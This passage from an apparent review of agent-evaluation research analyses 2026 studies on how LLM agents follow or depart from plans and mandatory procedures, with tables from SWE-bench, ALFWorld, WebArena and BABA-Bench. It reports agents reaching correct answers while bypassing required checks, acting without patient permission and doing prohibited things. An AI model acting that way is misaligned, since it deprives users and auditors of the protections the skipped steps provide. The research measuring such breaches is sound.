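Developers who keep checking the results need a wider interval. When Ameur and colleagues recalculated ordinary 95% intervals after every run, for up to 3,000 runs, the intervals contained the true rate at every check in only 53.5% of simulations. An interval designed for continuous monitoring contained it at every check in 99.5%. This interval applies only while the agent stays the same, so a developer who updates the agent has to start again.

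All these methods assume the human labels are correct. If people disagree as often as they did in the ALFWorld test, errors in their labels will affect the corrected rate, and the interval does not account for those errors.

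## How often agents depart from plans, and what follows

Most of the evidence on how often agents depart from their plans comes from two 2026 studies, one by Liu and colleagues on instructed plans and one by Oota and colleagues on declared plans.

### Compliance with the default plan

Liu and colleagues analysed 21,120 SWE-agent traces. Four models each attempted the 500 bugs in SWE-bench Verified under eight plan settings, which accounts for 16,000 runs. The rest are repeats and runs on a harder benchmark. One setting was the default plan (navigate, reproduce, patch, validate), and the other seven were:

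- no plan;
- the default plan without reproduction;
- the default plan without validation;
- the default plan with the project's existing tests run at the start and the end;
- the default plan with a summary of the changes before submission;
- the default plan with the patch before the reproduction test;
- the default plan, repeated in the prompt every five steps.

The table gives the results for the default plan. Compliance is the combined score for phases completed, their order and unplanned activity. The p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if compliance and success were unrelated.

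| Model | Bugs fixed | Compliance, bugs fixed | Compliance, bugs not fixed | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Devstral-small | 64.8% | 0.92 | 0.90 | 0.00001 |
| GPT-5 mini | 56.3% | 0.75 | 0.77 | 0.285 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 39.4% | 0.76 | 0.72 | 0.032 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 38.4% | 0.83 | 0.81 | 0.60 |

The two statistically significant differences, for Devstral-small and DeepSeek-R1, are small, and DeepSeek-R1's would not remain significant after a standard correction for running four tests. The study's introduction states that following the plan helps all the agents fix more bugs, but these figures don't show that.

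Similar scores can reflect different behaviour. Devstral-small carried out nearly every phase and lost marks mainly for running existing tests. DeepSeek-V3 did almost nothing outside the plan but left out more than a fifth of its phases. GPT-5 mini and DeepSeek-R1 left out between 24% and 32% of the phases. These three models usually skipped the reproduction test.

For GPT-5 mini, Liu and colleagues explain this as adaptation to the difficulty of the bug. The average share of phases it completed supports this only in part:

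| Difficulty | Bugs fixed | Bugs not fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 0.72 | 0.82 |
| Medium | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| Hard | 0.85 | 0.62 |

GPT-5 mini completed more phases on hard bugs than on easy ones when it fixed the bug, but fewer when it didn't. Its overall average was lower on the hard bugs unless it fixed more than about 43% of them. Only 45 of the 500 bugs are hard, with an estimated repair time of more than an hour.

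The relation between compliance and success therefore reverses between easy and hard bugs. When the obvious fix fails on an easy bug, the agent may write more tests, but on a hard bug it may never reach validation.

### What happens when the plan changes

All four models fixed fewer bugs without a plan. The drop was small for Devstral-small and GPT-5 mini, probably because their default behavior already resembles the plan. It was largest for DeepSeek-R1, even though that model followed the plan least on the bugs it failed to fix and nearly the least on those it fixed. So a plan may help even an agent that follows it poorly. Without a plan, both DeepSeek models mostly read some code, patched it and stopped.

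Removing a single phase from the plan could do more damage than removing the whole plan. When the plan left out reproduction, Devstral-small and GPT-5 mini partly followed it, against their habits. They wrote reproduction tests less consistently than they did with no plan at all, and they fixed noticeably fewer bugs. Removing validation hurt GPT-5 mini badly, because it normally uses that phase to catch its own faulty patches. DeepSeek-V3 tends to skip validation anyway and lost little.

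Liu and colleagues conclude that an incomplete plan is worse than none, but DeepSeek-R1's results only weakly support this. When the plan omitted reproduction, the model wrote malformed tool calls on 349 bugs, and the software eventually ended those runs. The same thing happened on 413 bugs when the only change was a request for a summary at the end, which is unrelated to fixing the bug. The altered prompts apparently disrupted the model's tool calls regardless of the plan's quality.

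The other additions had modest effects. Devstral-small and GPT-5 mini already ran the existing tests, so an instruction to do so changed little. DeepSeek-V3 fixed fewer bugs with that instruction, perhaps because the long test output led it to set up the test environment. The summary made almost no difference to these three models.

When the plan put the patch before the reproduction test, DeepSeek-V3 often followed that order. It fixed 196 bugs instead of 191, but the gain disappeared when the researchers counted only bugs with the same result in every repeat of the default setting. Devstral-small kept testing first, and its order score on the bugs it fixed fell from 0.99 to 0.75. Devstral-small and GPT-5 mini fixed somewhat fewer bugs. Liu and colleagues take such departures from the plan as a sign that agents put effective workflows ahead of the prescribed order, but the departures could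 equally be due to habit.

### Reminders and a harder benchmark

Repeating the plan every five steps raised the success rates of all four models, but compliance rose only for DeepSeek-V3, and by only 0.02. Liu and colleagues describe DeepSeek-R1's compliance as similar to before, but its average compliance on the bugs it failed to fix fell from 0.72 to 0.42.

The reminders must therefore have helped partly in a way the score doesn't measure. The researchers mention that the reminders stopped agents from wandering off, for example into unrelated directories. An agent that reads irrelevant files still counts as navigating, so its compliance stays the same when it stops reading them.

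On SWE-bench Pro, a set of harder bugs, compliance was 13% lower on average across the models and plan settings. The DeepSeek models spent much of their effort on repeated reading and patching and often didn't reach validation. Agents also gave up on reproduction tests early and checked their patches with existing tests, which the default plan doesn't mention.

This comparison uses only 31 bugs, chosen because at least one of the models had fixed them with the default plan. SWE-bench Pro is also less likely to have appeared in the models' training data. Compliance could be lower because the bugs are harder or because the models can rely less on memorised routines, and the study can't separate the two explanations.

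### Longer plans and declared plans

Agents followed declared plans less often under a stricter test. Oota and colleagues had DeepSeek-V4-Flash, Qwen3.6-35B and Gemma-4-26B write a plan, then put it in the prompt of an ordinary agent loop. The table shows the share of runs that passed the structure verifier, which requires every checkable step to be carried out in the declared order. Each range spans the results for the three models.

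| Benchmark | All plans | Under 4 steps | 4–5 steps | 6–7 steps | 8–10 steps | Over 10 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 22–27% | 53–92% | 37–50% | 5–21% | 0–1% | 0% |
| Mind2Web | 28–45% | 62–73% | 25–39% | 13–31% | 9–13% | 4–11% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 12–25% | 33–48% | 13–26% | 4–16% | 6–21% | 0–4% |
| WebArena | 42–68% | 66–85% | 59–69% | 40–64% | 18–52% | 5–33% |

WebArena, like Mind2Web, tests web browsing. Some of the groups of long plans contain few runs.

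The abstract gives a range of 22 to 45% for the first three benchmarks, but the study's table goes down to 12%, for Gemma on SWE-bench. The text also differs from the table on WebArena. The text gives pass rates of 66 to 69% and average plans of under four steps, but the average plan in the table has five to seven steps.

All-or-nothing scoring is harder on long plans, which explains some of the decline. On Mind2Web, DeepSeek's pass rate for plans of four or five steps implies that it carried out each step correctly about 81% of the time. At that rate, about 26% of plans with six or seven steps should pass, and 31% did. But on ALFWorld, Gemma's pass rate on the shorter plans implies that about 36% of the longer ones should pass, and only 5% did.

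The models labelled each plan with a planning method. In ALFWorld, hierarchical plans were roughly twice as long as sequential ones, and between 1 and 11% of them passed, compared with 31 to 49% of the sequential plans. Nobody has compared the two kinds at the same length, so the lower pass rate could be due to the hierarchical structure, the number of steps, or both.

The label raises a more basic problem. The prompt defined a sequential plan as one whose later steps may change in response to results, and DeepSeek chose this method for at least 107 of the 134 ALFWorld tasks. The method allows an agent to drop a step that has become unnecessary, but the verifier would fail the run for doing so. Even people who judged the same runs agreed only weakly on whether the agent had kept to its plan. The low pass rates therefore show that agents rarely carry out a declared list of steps exactly as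 written, but not that they ignore their plans.

### Why a correlation with success proves little

Even if compliance and success had risen together for every model, following the plan might not have caused the success. A simple task is easier both to do in an orderly way and to finish. A model that has memorised a fix may also have memorised the usual steps for reaching it.

Failure can also lower compliance, because an agent that never finds a patch has nothing to validate. In an extreme case, DeepSeek-R1's compliance under the plan without validation averaged 0.68 on the bugs it fixed and 0.46 on the others. Most of its runs in that setting ended early after repeated faulty tool calls, so it could neither complete the plan nor fix the bug.

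A weak correlation can be just as misleading. Suppose the refund agent skips the eligibility check in half of its runs, 5% of customers are not entitled to a refund, and nothing else goes wrong. The agent then reaches the right result in every run with a check and in 95% of the runs without one. Skipping the check accounts for every failure, but the correlation between checking and success is only 0.16.

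Oota and colleagues found similarly weak correlations between plan quality and success in ALFWorld. They calculated 20 correlations, one for each combination of two models, five ways of executing a plan and two repeats. The highest was 0.181, and 11 were slightly negative.

One reason may be that the ratings varied so little. On the scale from 0 to 3, nine of the ten averages lay between 2.44 and 2.84. The tenth, for Qwen's search plans, was 1.94, and those plans produced the two highest correlations. Noise in the ratings would also pull the correlations towards zero, and Jia and colleagues found that their judge rated plan quality less consistently than adherence.

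These ratings therefore predict success poorly, but the plan's content can still matter a great deal, as it did when Liu and colleagues removed validation from GPT-5 mini's plan.

### When software enforces the plan

An experiment that changes adherence directly would be better evidence than a correlation. Oota and colleagues came close to this by running each task through four executors, programs that control how the agent works through its plan:

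- The fixed executor carries out a complete plan without revising it.
- The sequential executor can revise the remaining steps after each one.
- The hierarchical executor breaks the task into sub-goals and passes them to workers.
- The search executor tries several plans from a fresh start, and a judge picks the best run.

The table compares task success with the plan only in the prompt, with the fixed executor, and with whichever executor did best.

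| Benchmark | Model | Plan in prompt | Fixed executor | Best executor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | DeepSeek-V4 | 48% | 56% | 92% (search) |
| ALFWorld | Qwen3.6 | 54% | 55% | 80% (search) |
| ALFWorld | Gemma-4 | 15% | 52% | 60% (hierarchical) |
| SWE-bench Verified | DeepSeek-V4 | 36% | 37% | 44% (hierarchical) |
| SWE-bench Verified | Qwen3.6 | 22% | 30% | 33% (hierarchical) |
| SWE-bench Verified | Gemma-4 | 13% | 25% | 29% (hierarchical) |
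| WebArena | DeepSeek-V4 | 47% | 37% | 58% (search) |
| WebArena | Qwen3.6 | 34% | 36% | 58% (search) |
| WebArena | Gemma-4 | 30% | 29% | 38% (hierarchical) |

The best executor did better than putting the plan in the prompt every time, sometimes by a wide margin. This included Mind2Web, although success there started at about 4% and never exceeded 15%. The advantage tended to be larger on longer tasks.

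The fixed executor best indicates what happens when software only holds an agent to its plan. With it, Gemma improved greatly on ALFWorld and SWE-bench. DeepSeek and Qwen gained only 1 to 8 percentage points on those benchmarks, and DeepSeek lost 10 points on WebArena. Most of the largest gains came from executors that do more than enforce a plan.

The search executor averaged 3.35 attempts per task. To allow for this, the researchers ran the ordinary loop, without a plan, three times and had the same judge choose the best run. DeepSeek then succeeded on 53% of ALFWorld tasks, compared with 92% for search, so extra attempts explain only part of that gain. On SWE-bench, the three ordinary runs did slightly better than search for both models tested.

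A shop could not use the search executor on live refunds, because it would have to refund a customer several times and then choose which refund to keep.

Choosing the best executor after seeing the results also makes enforcement look more effective than it is. When DeepSeek chose the planning method itself, it succeeded on 72% of ALFWorld tasks instead of 92%. On WebArena it succeeded on 46% of tasks, no better than with the plan in its prompt. The models' choices weren't tailored to the task either, since for every model and benchmark tested, randomly reassigning the chosen methods among the tasks would have produced about the same success rate.

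The study also doesn't show how much more faithful the enforced runs were, because the researchers counted their steps as correctly ordered by construction instead of running the verifier. The log can show that the software dispatched a step, but the step may still be unfinished.

The most successful executor on SWE-bench completed very little of its plans. With hierarchical plans, DeepSeek completed an average of 2.0 out of 13.7 steps and Qwen 2.4 out of 9.4. Each finished the whole plan in less than 1% of runs. These figures come from a single set of runs, but they make it unlikely that the higher success rate came from carrying out more of the plan.

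### Releasing a procedure one step at a time

*One Step at a Time* (Schabert and Peters, 2026) makes a cleaner comparison by keeping the plan the same and changing only how the agent receives it. The plans were written business procedures, such as classifying dangerous goods or handling customer complaints. In one condition, the prompt contained the whole procedure. In the other, a server released one step and waited for the agent to report its result before releasing the next. Four models completed 15,475 trials in total.

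Releasing the steps one at a time raised adherence from 76–95% of trials to 95–99%. This measure is lenient, because a trial counts as adherent if the agent called at least half of the expected tools, in any order. When the rule required every tool, releasing the steps one at a time lowered adherence for two of the models, from 87 to 84% for GLM 5 and from 89 to 83% for Kimi K2.5.

The effect on accuracy depended on the model. For Ministral 3 8B, the smallest, the share of answers that were both correct and backed by an adherent run rose by 6.5 percentage points. The three larger models lost 2.5 to 4.7 points of overall accuracy. Accuracy fell in branching procedures that required the agent to look ahead or use a later instruction to correct an early mistake, because an agent that sees one step at a time can't do either. Elkoussy and Perez likewise found that enforcing their temporal rules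 lowered accuracy for most of their models.

Enforcing a procedure also enforces any faults in it. Schabert and Peters left out one task, warehouse package inspection, because its barcode tool was broken and an agent that followed the procedure would be wrong in 41% of cases. An agent that noticed the fault and worked around it would have answered more cases correctly but received a lower adherence score.

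### Right results by the wrong route

Agents can also reach the right answer without doing the work the procedure requires. Shortcuts were especially common in one of this study's procedures, modelled on the checks a bank makes on a business customer. With the full procedure in the prompt, each model bypassed the required checks in 31 to 49% of its correct answers. Releasing the steps one at a time cut this to between 0 and 8%.

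Clearer instructions can make such shortcuts more common. In a preliminary test, Schabert and Peters rewrote the procedures with explicit requirements, thresholds and tool names. DeepSeek-V3.2's accuracy rose from 61% to 83%, but the share of its correct answers reached without doing the required work also rose, from 0.3% to 5.1%. The more exact text apparently let the model infer some answers without calling the tools.

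*Beyond Task Completion* (2026) uses the term "corrupt success" for reaching a correct final state by breaking mandatory constraints. How often this happens depends on which constraints the evaluator counts. In *Willful Disobedience* (2026), 48 of 58 Claude 3.5 Sonnet runs with a perfect score on tau2-bench contained at least one breach of procedure. One kind of breach was doing arithmetic in the text instead of calling the required calculator. In the example given, the agent correctly added $248 and $259 to get $507. That breach did no harm, but the same habit could produce a wrong total in another run.

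No published study appears to measure plan adherence in the leading models of late 2026. The two main studies tested agents that used older or smaller models. The closest evidence on newer models comes from *BABA-Bench* (Vasudevan, Mehta and Sweeney, 2026), which tested whether agents follow a required procedure, not whether they follow a plan.

The 47 simulated cases come from the work of patient advocates, who help people obtain care. In one, the agent has to get a walker for a patient with two kinds of public insurance. It must find out which one pays, obtain a prescription and place the order, with the patient's permission. Software checks each action as it happens, so scoring doesn't involve an LLM judge.

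Fourteen models completed 1,974 runs, and 921 of these achieved everything the case required. Of those 921, 254 (28%) broke at least one rule: 164 lacked a necessary permission, 126 acted or made a statement without the required evidence, and 88 did something the case prohibited. Some runs broke rules in more than one of these ways.

| Model | Reached every outcome | Also broke no rule |
|---|---|---|
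| Claude Opus 5 | 81.6% | 52.5% |
| Grok 4.6 | 66.0% | 52.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 60.3% | 49.6% |

Claude Opus 5 was the most successful by outcome, but it broke a rule in more than a third of its successful runs, compared with about 18% for GPT-5.6 Sol. A developer who chose a model by outcome alone would have missed that difference.

Vasudevan and colleagues also gave two models a verified route. The share of runs that succeeded without breaking a rule rose from 29.8% to 91.5% for one model and from 44.0% to 97.2% for the other. So these models can usually carry out a long task properly when they have a complete plan that works. The score doesn't show how closely they followed the route, because a model could also pass by taking another valid one. But the result suggests that some departures from declared plans happen because an agent writes its plan before it knows enough about the task.

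### Lapse or adaptation

When a single trace can't show whether a skipped step was a lapse or a sensible adaptation, repeated runs may help, because an adaptation should depend on the circumstances. At least on the bugs it fixed, GPT-5 mini tended to skip the reproduction test when the bug report already located the fault, which is consistent with adaptation. Devstral-small's habit of testing first, even when told to patch first, doesn't fit that pattern.

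The plan's purpose determines which reading matters more. In bug fixing, the plan is a means to a working patch, so a missing reproduction test does little harm if the patch works and the tests are good enough to show it. Liu and colleagues suggest monitoring compliance during a run and sending a reminder or refining the plan when a deviation seems harmful. A developer could try this without requiring the agent to complete every phase.

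In other work, skipping a required step is a failure even if the result is right, because the procedure is part of what the agent has to deliver. A patient's consent protects their right to decide who sees their records, and a good outcome can't replace it. Checks on a business customer exist to catch the rare fraud and to leave a record that an auditor can inspect, and a correct guess does neither. Skipping a step is also a failure when a person has approved the plan on the understanding that the agent will carry it out.

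Many plans contain some steps that the agent can vary and others that it must follow. The refund agent can look up the order before or after reading the policy, and it can add an internal note, but it must not pay the refund before checking eligibility. If the shop marks that check as mandatory, an evaluator can report every skipped check separately and judge other departures by whether they led to errors or wasted work.

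A mandatory step can still be wrong for a particular case. If the eligibility tool is broken, the agent shouldn't pay without a check, but it also shouldn't act on a result it has reason to think is false. It could stop and refer the case to a person. An adherence score would count this as an unfinished plan unless the shop had included referral as a permitted ending.
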